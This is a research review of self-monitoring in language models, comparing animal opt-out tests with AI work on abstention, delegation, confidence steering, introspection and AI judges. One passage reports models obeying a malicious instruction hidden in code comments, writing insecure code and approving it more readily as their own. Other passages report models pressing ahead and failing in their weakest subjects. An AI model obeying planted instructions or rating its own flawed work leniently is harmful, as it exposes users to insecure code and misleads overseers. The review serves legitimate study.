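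Feedback can also be used to train the solver. When Wu and Raghunathan trained the solver to revise its answers using the checker's feedback, the accuracy of its first attempts on the difficult problems also rose, from 36.7% to 47.7%. Further ordinary training in solving had no such effect. Most of the benefit did not depend on the trained checker, so practice at revising seems to have mattered more than the quality of the feedback. Across both levels of difficulty, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the solver used its own untrained feedback, and to 31.2% with the trained checker.

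### Tracing verdicts to training data

These experiments add a known kind of training to a finished or partly finished model, so they do not show where its original ability to check came from. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this question using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about material in that data and compared them with questions about later events. After the models answered, the researchers asked them whether their answers were right.

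The paper concludes that the largest model, with 32 billion weights, judges its answers reliably on material it has seen but not on new material. The last column of the table gives the score for accepting every answer or rejecting every answer, whichever is better.

| Questions | Answers right | Verdicts right | Best fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, in training data | 83.0% | 83.8% | 83.0% (accept) |
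| Web, in training data | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% (accept) |
| News quiz, after training | 43.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% (reject) |
| Current events, after training | 43.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% (reject) |

On both seen and unseen material, the verdicts were about as accurate as giving the same verdict every time would have been. This was also true for both common and rare subjects. For the most common subjects in the training data, 92.2% of the answers and 92.3% of the verdicts were right. For subjects that appeared only once, 68.2% of the answers and 67.0% of the verdicts were right. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers. The verdicts may therefore have been less accurate on new material because fewer of the answers were right, not because the model lost the ability to judge them.

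The choice of new questions makes the comparison even harder. To exclude facts the models might already have encountered, the researchers kept only questions that three OLMo 2 models had each failed in all 11 attempts when given no answer options. Many of the right answers in the multiple-choice test were therefore probably guesses, which would give a checker little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones.

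The study also does not establish whether models learn to answer questions and to check answers from the same data. It identifies whether a fact was in the training data, but not which documents taught a model either skill. To find out, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without a particular kind of document, such as marked homework, and measure how much each skill changes.

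## Whether the judgement guides what the system does next

A more accurate judgement is useful only if it changes what the model does, such as declining a question or passing it to someone else. Such behaviour is also evidence of monitoring, and in one respect it is better evidence than a model's reports about itself. Ackerman argues in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) that language models have learned from human writing that includes people's descriptions of their own doubts. A model can therefore write "I'm not sure" wherever a person would, whatever its internal state. Imitation helps less in deciding which questions to decline, because a model's errors are not always the same as those of people or other models.

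### Tests for animals that cannot report

Animals can't report on their own judgements, so psychologists look for choices that would help an animal only if it could tell when it was likely to fail. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes an experiment by the psychologist David Smith, who trained a dolphin named Natua to swim to one of two levers depending on whether a sound was high or low. Natua got a fish for each right choice. Some sounds were hard to classify, so Smith added a third lever that brought up an easier trial, and Natua learned to use it.

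Many later tests offer a small but certain reward for declining. In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) gives the two signs researchers look for: the animal declines hard trials more often than easy ones, and it does worse when it has to answer than when it chooses to. Dolphins, rats, rhesus monkeys and honeybees have shown behaviour of this kind.

The comparison with forced trials matters because it can hold the stimulus fixed. Suppose a monkey classifies a shape correctly 60% of the time when it must answer. When it may decline, it answers on half of the trials and is right on 75% of those. The shape is the same throughout, so the choice to answer must have depended on something inside the monkey that varied from trial to trial.

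An animal that never declines a trial may still be able to monitor its own performance. In one rat experiment, a right answer earned six units of reward and declining earned three. Five rats hardly ever declined, and the experimenters thought these rats had not learned how the apparatus worked. A forum post, *metacognition in the rat*, points out that a pure guess between two options is right half the time and so earns three units on average, as much as declining. A first-order system's confidence in a two-way choice cannot fall below 0.5, so with these rewards it should always answer, however good its monitoring.

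Watson found something similar in a simulation of evolution. Each animal had a fixed bias towards accepting or declining trials. Animals could also evolve the ability to estimate their chance of success on each trial, but this ability carried a fitness penalty. When the trials varied little in difficulty, the animals mostly evolved a suitable bias and not the ability. The ability evolved when difficulty varied widely, or when the task was usually hard but success brought a large reward.

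### Declining without judging oneself

*Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* notes that monkeys sorting stimuli by brightness, length or size tend to decline trials near the boundary between the categories, where they make most of their errors. But they could do this without monitoring their own performance. Stimuli near the boundary earn fewer rewards, so an animal can learn to treat them as a third category for which declining is the best response. It would then be classifying the stimulus, much as a language model might reject an answer because the question looks hard. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* reports that animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they decline strategically, which gives them plenty of opportunity to learn such a rule.

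To answer this objection, researchers need to show that the cue for declining is private, that is, internal to the animal and unavailable to an observer. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews the controls. Some experimenters gave the animals new stimuli or a new task to see whether they still declined the right trials. Others withheld all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, so that the animals could not link an outcome to a particular stimulus.

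Memory tests provide another control, because the same picture can be easy to remember on one trial and hard on the next. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Hampton in which macaques had to pick out a picture they had seen earlier. On some trials, they could decline the test and get a less preferred food instead. They declined more often after long delays, which they could have learned to do from the delay alone. But after long delays they were also more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline, and the length of the delay cannot explain that difference.

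Another objection is that an animal may decline only because it has a weak urge to pick either answer, without assessing them. Researchers call this response competition, and they can avoid it by separating the answer from the judgement of it. In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys first picked a picture and then bet on their choice. One icon gave a large reward if they were right and nothing if they were wrong, and the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct choices than after errors.

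Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple association cannot fully explain the results in primates. They also caution against setting too strict a standard, since people may themselves rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge.

### Opt-out tests for trained networks

*Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke, 2025) describes an opt-out test given to deep reinforcement learning agents and to vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The systems learned to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity, and were rewarded for right choices and punished for wrong ones. The researchers measured how often the systems made no choice and how this changed with similarity. They found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitor their uncertainty.

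The objection from learning is especially strong for reinforcement learning agents, because they learn from reward. An agent that has lost points on similar stimuli will learn to decline them, so declining more often when stimuli are similar is weak evidence that it judges its own performance. The controls used with animals would give better evidence, such as comparing free and forced choices on identical stimuli, or testing the agent on a new task without further rewards.

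### Abstention with and without an invitation

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues addressed several of these problems in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. Unlike experiments with animals, the experiment did not use rewards to teach the models to decline questions.

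In the first phase, the models had to pick an option. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They took the probability each model gave its chosen option and rescaled it to match the model's accuracy on other questions. They also showed each model its answer in a new prompt and asked it to state its confidence. Neither measure could reflect a decision to abstain, because abstaining was not yet allowed.

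The second phase added a fifth option to the same questions. The prompt instructed the models to choose it if no other option seemed clearly correct, and stated that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share of questions it abstained on | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
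| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

Abstaining made the remaining answers more accurate, but if GPT-4o's answers otherwise stayed the same, it withheld 53% of its right answers along with 63% of its wrong ones.

The researchers then tested whether confidence in the first phase predicted abstention in the second. They used a logistic model, which converts a weighted sum of predictors into a probability. For Gemma, the fitted model was

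P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = 2.69 − 5.57 × confidence − 0.84 × ease

Here confidence is the rescaled probability of the chosen option, and ease is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right with the answer options shuffled. On a question of average ease (0.66), Gemma abstains 61% of the time when its confidence is 0.3 and 23% of the time when it is 0.6. It is equally likely to abstain or answer at a confidence of about 0.38.

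Including ease in the statistical model tests whether the language models declined questions because they are hard for everyone. Once confidence was included, ease still had some effect in Gemma but added little or nothing in the other three models. For GPT-4o, the researchers also controlled for how closely Wikipedia text matched the question and for a numerical summary of the question's wording and topic. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any of these alternatives. But the numerical summary kept only 23% of the variation among the questions, so it may have missed some cues.

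Response competition could still explain the abstentions. Abstaining was a fifth option alongside the four answers, so the model could have chosen it because none of the answers had much support. If so, the same signal determines both which answer the model gives and whether it gives one, and the model does not need a separate monitor.

### Steering a model towards or away from an answer

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma's activations at the last token of the prompt, much as in the experiments on verbal confidence. Here they derived the steering direction by contrasting 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with 25 on which it favoured the answer only slightly. They then tested this direction on 500 new questions.

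Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect if steering towards high confidence made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

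The researchers then examined how steering had this effect using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate quantity. The shift in confidence from the abstain option to the best answer accounted for 67.1% of the effect, or about 71% when the analysis controlled for difficulty. A change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence accounted for 26.2%. The researchers conclude that steering worked mainly by changing confidence, and much less by changing the policy for using it.

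This division is less informative than it looks. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option had more probability than the best answer. The first quantity tracks changes in the margin between those two probabilities, so it is bound to account for much of the effect. The researchers also used this margin to choose the 50 questions for the steering direction, which may therefore partly be a direction for choosing the fifth option.

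The experiment therefore shows that the direction controls abstention, but not that it represents confidence in the answer. The researchers took it from the second phase to match the context in which they would apply it. The model had no abstain option in the first phase, so a direction from that phase would be harder to explain as a mere preference for abstaining. If that direction also changed abstention, the case for confidence as the cause would be much stronger.

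### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to assess their confidence silently, answer if it was above a threshold, and otherwise abstain by asking an all-knowing adviser for help. The researchers varied the threshold from 0 to 100 percent. All four models abstained more often as it rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they abstained on.

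The models did not follow the rule exactly. Under the rule, a model switches from answering to abstaining when the threshold reaches its confidence. But at 80% confidence, the models were already abstaining half the time at thresholds of about 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

The prompt's wording also affected how often Gemma abstained. With the original prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The same model can appear almost unable to regulate its answers or quite good at it, depending on how the prompt describes the rule.

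### Two measures of confidence that both predict abstention

The models' stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers poorly, with AUROCs of .53 to .60, compared with .63 to .75 for the rescaled probability. Yet adding stated confidence improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even when the analysis already included the probability and the controls for difficulty. For GPT-4o in the second phase, it raised a standard measure of fit from .153 to .215. The probability also improved predictions when the analysis already included stated confidence.

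They interpret this as a sign that abstention depends partly on evaluating the answer, as in the second-order account, and not only on the strength of the evidence that produced it. But two measures can each add information even if both reflect the same signal. Two imprecise thermometers in the same room predict the temperature better together than either does alone, because their errors partly cancel out. The researchers describe both measures as imperfect readouts of a richer internal state. They found that activations just before the answer could account for nearly everything that either measure explained about the other.

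These activations still predicted abstention well (AUROC .77) after the researchers removed what the two confidence measures could explain. What the remaining information represents is unknown. It does not seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers are right, because a probe for correctness predicted abstention no better than chance after the researchers accounted for the two measures. The models seem to abstain according to how sure they are, which in these experiments was only a moderate guide to whether they were right.

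### Passing a question to a teammate

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the team's number of correct answers. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate got each one right, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is. Suppose each would get 50% right alone. If the model delegates at random, the team also gets 50%. If it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team gets 75%, since the teammate answers half of those correctly.

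Ackerman had tested each model on the same questions beforehand, so he could check whether it kept the ones it could answer. The questions covered obscure facts and graduate-level science, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. To rule out surface cues, Ackerman controlled for topic, answer type, question length and the share of non-letter characters, and for human difficulty ratings on the science questions. For some models, the analysis also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

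With these controls, many of the 17 models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Earlier correctness may be too strict a standard, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spread its probability over the options. The strongest correlation with entropy was nearly 0.5. This suggests that the models acted on some internal trace of their uncertainty, but a first-order signal would be enough to explain the result.

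Ackerman also tested for response competition by having the models decide whether to answer or delegate before they could give any answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained. Ackerman separately asked the models how confident they were. Compared with their decisions in the game, their ratings followed surface cues more closely and, in most cases, entropy less closely, which supports preferring behaviour over self-report.

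Several findings explain why Ackerman calls the ability limited. Few models showed it on all four sets of questions, and surface cues often influenced decisions at least as much as the model's own uncertainty. Some of these cues were misleading. Several models delegated factual questions more often when the answers were numerical, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 points on one set and 8.6 on another.

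Factors other than poor monitoring also contributed. OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering, and some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Uncertainty also changed with the context, since models changed their earlier answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer themselves.

### Avoiding an answer the model cannot see

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model gets a question from the earlier test and is told that its previous answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It must then give a different answer without seeing the previous one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said.

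Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version that told them their response had been lost in transmission. A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game has raised its rate by 40 of a possible 80 points, so it scores 50%. The best models scored about 50%.

A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making its answers more variable. Ackerman looked for signs of each strategy. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results on both multiple-choice sets fit none of them. For instance, when these models changed an answer, they switched to their original second choice more often than chance would predict.

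This result concerns predicting an answer, which is a different ability from judging one. A model can predict that it would say 398 without detecting that 398 is wrong. The models that did well at this game were also different from those that did well at the delegation game.

### Models that go ahead in their weakest subjects

Abstention matters more when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that agents need to both assess their uncertainty and act on it, because they must decide when they have enough information, when to verify it and when to stop.

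In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested 16 models on 597 tasks of this kind. Each task had two parts that required skills in different subjects, so a model could be strong in one and weak in the other. Wang counted a subject as weak if the model's accuracy in it was below that model's own median in an earlier test. The main measure was the share of parts in weak subjects that the model attempted by itself and got wrong. Asking for help or using a tool did not count as a failure.

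| Condition | Failures on weak-subject parts |
|---|---|
| No information about the model's strengths | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction on how to act | 51.4% |
| An outside system enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Wang concludes that models have partial knowledge of their strengths but do not act on it, and that outside constraints work better than improving that knowledge. The second conclusion needs some qualification because, in the last condition, the outside system made the decision instead of the model, and parts the model did not attempt could not count as its failures. The model would have got 38.7% of the diverted tasks right. When Wang assumed that whoever received these tasks would get only about half right, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a real but much smaller improvement.

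The evidence for self-knowledge is also too weak to support the conclusion. One of Wang's main measures, the MIRROR gap, compares a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers with its accuracy when it answers freely. Both accuracies measure success at the task, so the gap between them does not show whether the model knows where it is weak.

Another of Wang's comparisons suggests poor monitoring of individual answers. When a system diverted the answers in which a model had least confidence, up to 48.4% of the total, 31.7% of weak-subject parts still ended in failure. Diverting the same share at random would reduce a 60% failure rate to about 31%. If the failure rate here also started at 60%, the confidence estimates gave almost no help in finding errors, and a model that acted on them would have done little better than one that diverted answers at random.

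### Why the results differ

DeepSeek-V3's willingness to hold back depended heavily on the setting. It abstained on 82% of the factual questions, but Wang's results list it as failing on 100% of weak-subject parts, which would mean that it always went ahead. (The text of the paper gives 93.7% as the highest rate for any model.) A fixed level of caution cannot explain both results. The abstention prompt told models to be careful and listed the option to abstain next to the answers. Wang's basic condition gave models no information about where they were weak, and deciding whether to go ahead was only one part of a larger task.

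The studies also measure different aspects of the same behaviour. The abstention study tests whether a model declines the questions it is less sure of, while Wang counts how often it goes ahead and is wrong. The results are compatible, because a model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second if its confidence is a poor guide to correctness or its threshold for acting is too low. Models can use their uncertainty when clearly prompted to, but they use it imprecisely and often don't use it unprompted. In the keep-or-withdraw battery, some models kept or withdrew nearly everything.

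When a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, this does not show whether it misjudged the answer or judged it correctly but did not act on the judgement. The same is true of the people in Nelson and Narens's example who stopped studying too early. A model that correctly judged its answer to be wrong may have had no incentive to decline, like the rats, or training may have given it a habit of answering.

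One way to tell a monitoring failure from a regulation failure is to give the model a reliable verdict on its answers and see whether its behaviour changes. If it then declines the questions it would get wrong, it had lacked only the verdict, but if it still answers them, the problem lies at least partly in regulation. Wang's second condition comes close to this test. It gave models their own scores by subject, and failures did not fall. But a subject score does not identify which answers are wrong, and a model may reasonably attempt a question in a weak subject if it has a good chance of getting that one right. The test would be much more decisive with verdicts on individual answers and stated penalties for errors and for asking for help.

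## Whose work and which standard the monitor judges

When a model withdraws an answer, it may be using information about itself that no other judge has, or it may only be judging the text as another model could. It is also unclear whether its verdict follows the user's standard or reflects a general impression of quality. Researchers can test both questions by keeping the output fixed and changing either who appears to have produced it or what the judge has to assess.

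### The same code from different authors

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches (program changes meant to fix a reported problem) and then rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests determined which patches worked. In the neutral condition, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own work, either in an earlier turn or in the same reply as the rating.

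GPT-5 separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly in the neutral condition, where it saw the patch afresh (AUROC .99), but less well when the patch was in an earlier turn (.92) or in the same reply (.89). In the last two conditions, its ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. A model that continues its own conversation has at least as much information about how it wrote the patch as one that sees the patch afresh, so it should have judged its patches best there if that information helped.

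Changing only the stated author, while keeping the neutral layout, typically moved average ratings of risky patches by less than half a point out of 10, so telling the model that the patch was its own does not explain the effect. The effect was also much weaker when another model had written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of .99 on GPT-5's patches even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but across pairs of models the bias was largest when a model judged its own patches.

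In one test, models followed a malicious instruction hidden in a program's comments and wrote insecure code. They were five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as their own. Longer reasoning did not consistently help, but moving the code into a new conversation did. The models could evidently judge the code, but they did so less well in the conversation where they had written it.

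Tsui looked for the cause of a similar asymmetry, in which ordinary models correct a planted error in a user's message but often leave the same error in their own reply. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, he found a direction in the activations that distinguished errors in the user's message from errors in the model's reply. When he steered a model along this direction, so that its own error looked more like a user's, the model corrected the error more often. Steering by the same amount in a random direction generally had little effect. He derived the direction from grade-school problems, but it also worked on other kinds of error.

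The two positions differed only in the marker showing whose turn it was, so Tsui limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship. Training may have produced the asymmetry. The ordinary training sets he examined contained almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway. After he fine-tuned one of the models on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which contained such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%, even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics and the test mostly was. The blind spot looks more like a habit of continuing than a lack of information about the error.

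### Predicting one's own success

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison, counting a model as introspecting only if it reports on its own state better than another model can when given the same prompt and output. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues applied a similar comparison to correctness. They recorded a model's activations at the end of a question, before it answered, and trained a probe on them to predict whether the answer would be right. They trained a second probe to predict whether that same answer would be right from the activations of a different model reading the question.

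Across all questions, the other model's activations were usually as useful as the model's own. But the three models tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe could do well by predicting whether the other model would succeed. To remove this shortcut, the researchers also tested the probes on questions that only one of the two models got right. A model's own activations then gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

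The factual advantage grew through the layers, which the researchers consider consistent with the model retrieving facts from its own memory. If so, the information is private but may not be separate from answering, because whether the model retrieves a fact determines both what it answers and whether the answer is right. The probe also read the activations before there was any answer to judge.

Two training experiments found that models had no advantage in judging their own answers or predicting their own behaviour. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, once trained to predict whether answers were correct, judged Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did after the same kind of training. The paper concludes that the judge's strength matters more than whether it wrote the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two smaller models to predict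 how their own behaviour would change under different conditions, and trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did.

Both results show that a model can become good at judging its own work without private information. They don't rule out that the models have such information, because a stronger judge can make up for lacking it by knowing more answers, and training on past behaviour may teach a model to rely on patterns that any observer could learn.

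### Reporting on activations

A more direct test asks a model to report something that exists only inside it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed a technique called neurofeedback, in which people see a score computed from their own brain activity. The researchers gave a model sentences about moral and immoral behaviour and computed a score for each:

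score = a · w

Here a is the model's average activation over the sentence, and w is a chosen direction. Sentences with high scores got one label and those with low scores got another. The model saw a series of labelled sentences, with no explanation of the labels, and had to predict the label of a new sentence.

Llama-3.1-8B learned some directions much better than others, and did best on the one that separated moral from immoral sentences. Among directions chosen only by how much the activations varied along them, it did better on those with more variation. Its accuracy was always well below what the activations would allow in principle. Li and colleagues infer that models can report only a small part of what happens inside them.

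The best result is also the easiest to explain without access to activations. A sentence's score on the moral direction depends largely on what the sentence describes, so an outside reader could learn to predict it. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) points out that, in the related task of controlling a score, a model can raise the score by noticing what kind of sentence has earned a high one. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also argues that the earlier control experiments did not ensure privileged access. With a stricter design, it still found statistically significant control in some settings, across four models and three sets of sentences.

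Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, added the missing comparison with another model. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is the capital of France?", often preceded by a false claim that it is New York. While the model reasoned towards an answer, the researchers measured how strongly its activations represented each city. They copied an activation into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text named the city. Over a whole response, the strength of "Paris" is

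strength = activations that produce the name "Paris" / activations tested

The researchers divided these strengths into low, medium and high. They then showed each model 30 questions with their labels, without explaining what the labels meant, and asked it to predict the labels of other questions. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. On questions where the two models' strengths differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's.

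The researchers also added an activation representing the false answer while Gemma read the question, which raised the share of "high" predictions for that answer from 17% to 47%. Adding an activation for an unrelated answer had little effect. This suggests that the prediction depends on the model's internal state and not only on the words of the question.

But the added activation may work much like an extra mention of New York in the text, and Gemma could respond to it as part of the question without monitoring its own state. The better self-prediction also has a simple explanation. The labels came from an earlier run in which the model answered the question. When it reads the same question again, it probably begins the same process, and the early result would help predict its own labels more than the other model's. Yalon and colleagues say that only an analysis of the mechanism could confirm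 a distinct second-order process.

An answer's strength is also different from its correctness. A model could accurately report that "New York" is its dominant answer without detecting that the answer is wrong.

### Access without separateness, and the reverse

A model can have privileged access to its own states without monitoring its performance separately from acting. Suppose it can report that it gave 398 a probability of 0.4 as the product of 17 and 24, and no other model can determine that probability. The report still only restates the signal that selected the answer.

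A system also does not need access to private information to monitor its work separately from doing it. Checking 398 against the rule about multiples of 3 is separate from multiplying, and a model could check a person's answer in the same way. Fleming and Daw's second-order model likewise treats judging one's own choice as equivalent to judging another actor's.

Private information could still improve a monitor. For example, a record that the model hesitated at a particular step would help the monitor locate a mistake. To show that such information makes a separate contribution, an experiment would need the model to judge its own work more accurately than an equally capable outside judge that is also given the answer's probability.

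### The same summary by two standards

The corresponding test for which standard the monitor uses needs outputs that are good in one respect and bad in another. Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words. One summary is entirely true but runs to 300 words, while another has 80 words but gets the main event wrong.

| Summary | Correct verdict on accuracy | Correct verdict on length |
|---|---|---|
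| True, 300 words | Pass | Fail |
| False, 80 words | Fail | Pass |

A judge with only a general sense of quality would give each summary the same verdict on both standards. The second summary is needed because a judge that always passes summaries on accuracy and fails them on length would be right about the first one without reading it.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested this by changing texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and found that language models confused the criteria. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead kept medical responses fixed and reversed the criterion. If the original criterion required a response to name a dose, for instance, the reversed one would require it not to. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have reversed its verdict every time, but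 it did so in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

This does not show that the judge relied on general quality. When the researchers kept the criterion fixed and replaced a response that met it with one that did not, the verdict changed in only 37.7% of cases. The judge was small and often missed changes of either kind. Another model wrote the reversed criteria and the replacement responses, so some reversals may have been faulty despite the researchers' checks.

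Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion without the response, and it did better than chance. This is not necessarily a fault, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. But predicting verdicts this way is like judging an answer by the difficulty of the question, and it may account for part of a high score on a test of judging.

A judge can follow a standard only if it notices the property that the standard concerns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured this for seven judges with the standard held fixed. The judges had to assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers made some edits that should leave the verdict alone, such as reordering clauses, and some that should change it, such as removing a "may". They computed

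S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0, so stability alone doesn't show whether a judge applies the standard. At settings that kept S at 0.9 or more, the judges had an S of 0.945 and an R of 0.319. They detected changes that made a claim cover more cases more often than changes that made it more confident. In a test that varies the standard, such a judge could give the same verdict twice only because it missed the relevant detail.

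### When the standards conflict

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test built around conflicts between criteria. People compared pairs of responses to prompts with images, judging one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy, clarity or conciseness. Models then made the same comparisons. The strongest models matched the human preference on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended prompts and 53.2% of the reasoning prompts.

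These figures seem low, but they exceed the most that a judge could score if it always preferred the same response whatever the criterion. Such a judge must make a mistake whenever the human preferences conflicted across criteria, as they did for 206 of the 299 open-ended prompts and 109 of the 126 reasoning prompts, so even with perfect judgement of overall quality it could score at most 31.1% on open-ended prompts and 13.5% on reasoning ones. The reasoning result is therefore strong evidence that the best models follow the criterion at least some of the time. The open-ended result is barely above the limit, though in practice such a judge would probably score well below it.

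The totals are also low partly because a judge had to get every criterion for a prompt right, and there were about 3.3 criteria per prompt. If errors were independent, a judge that was right on about 72% of individual open-ended criteria would get them all right about a third of the time. The comparisons were also unusually hard because the researchers had removed pairs on which three strong models agreed about overall quality.

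People mix up standards too. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's judgement of one quality influences their judgement of others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in essay scoring as the correlation that remained between scores on different traits after a statistical model had accounted for what they should share. The correlation averaged .26 for 12 language models. For one group of trained human raters it was between 0 and .07, and for another it was as high as .26. When the researchers analysed people and models together, the same human raters had values of .36 to .59. Comparisons of halo between studies are therefore unreliable, and these results do not show that models are worse than people at keeping standards apart.

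### Standards inside the judge

The final score may also leave out distinctions the model has made. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They recorded the model's activations just before each rating and broke them down into features, each active for only some inputs. They then selected the features that were active more often for either the summaries experts had rated well or those they had rated badly.

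Each criterion had its own set of 42 to 87 features, and the sets for different criteria overlapped less than sets selected repeatedly for the same criterion. In seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion, more features marked bad summaries than good ones, which resembles a search for faults. Probes using these features usually agreed with the experts more closely than the model's own ratings did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemma's own fluency ratings scored −.42 and the probe scored .56.

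The distinct feature sets do not by themselves show that the models applied distinct standards. The researchers chose the features for each criterion using the experts' ratings on that criterion, and those ratings differ between criteria. The sets could therefore differ even if the model represented a summary the same way whichever criterion it was asked about. A cleaner test would measure how the activations for one summary change when only the criterion changes.

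The fluency result has other possible explanations. The models had instructions to penalise formatting problems, and the summaries were all in lower case, so the models may have applied a standard that the experts did not. The probe had learned the experts' standard from their ratings. Its training and test sets also contained summaries of the same articles by the same systems, which may have made its task easier. In one case, Gemma's own ratings for consistency agreed with the experts' ratings better than the probe did (.64 against .56).

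In these studies, models mostly judged other systems' work. To test self-monitoring, researchers could have a model write a summary and then judge it for accuracy and for length, once in the same conversation and once in a new one. If the model followed the standard only in the new conversation, the problem would lie in how it treats its own work. If it failed in both, it would lack the ability either to apply the standard or to notice the relevant details.

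### Monitoring without concepts of mind

Philosophers disagree about what a system must understand to evaluate itself. One long-standing view in developmental psychology is that people can monitor their minds only if they can represent mental states as mental states. On this view, being unsure of an answer means judging that one does not know it, which requires a concept of knowledge. Children seem to acquire the relevant concepts around age five.

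Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, argues that this requirement is too strong. She distinguishes conceptual metacognition, which uses beliefs about one's own mind, from procedural metacognition, which does not. In the procedural kind, the system uses cues from its own processing, such as how long an answer takes or how many alternatives come up, and learns from experience which cues go with success. In people, this produces a feeling of confidence or doubt that can guide a decision, even in someone who has no concept of doubt.

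Her main evidence comes from young children. In one experiment, three-year-olds could skip questions in a memory test, and they were more accurate on the questions they accepted than on those they skipped. In another, children of about three and a half rated their confidence by choosing among five faces. When they were right, their ratings were no higher, but they looked longer at the confident faces. In a third study, children's skill at skipping trials did not correlate with their understanding of other people's false beliefs.

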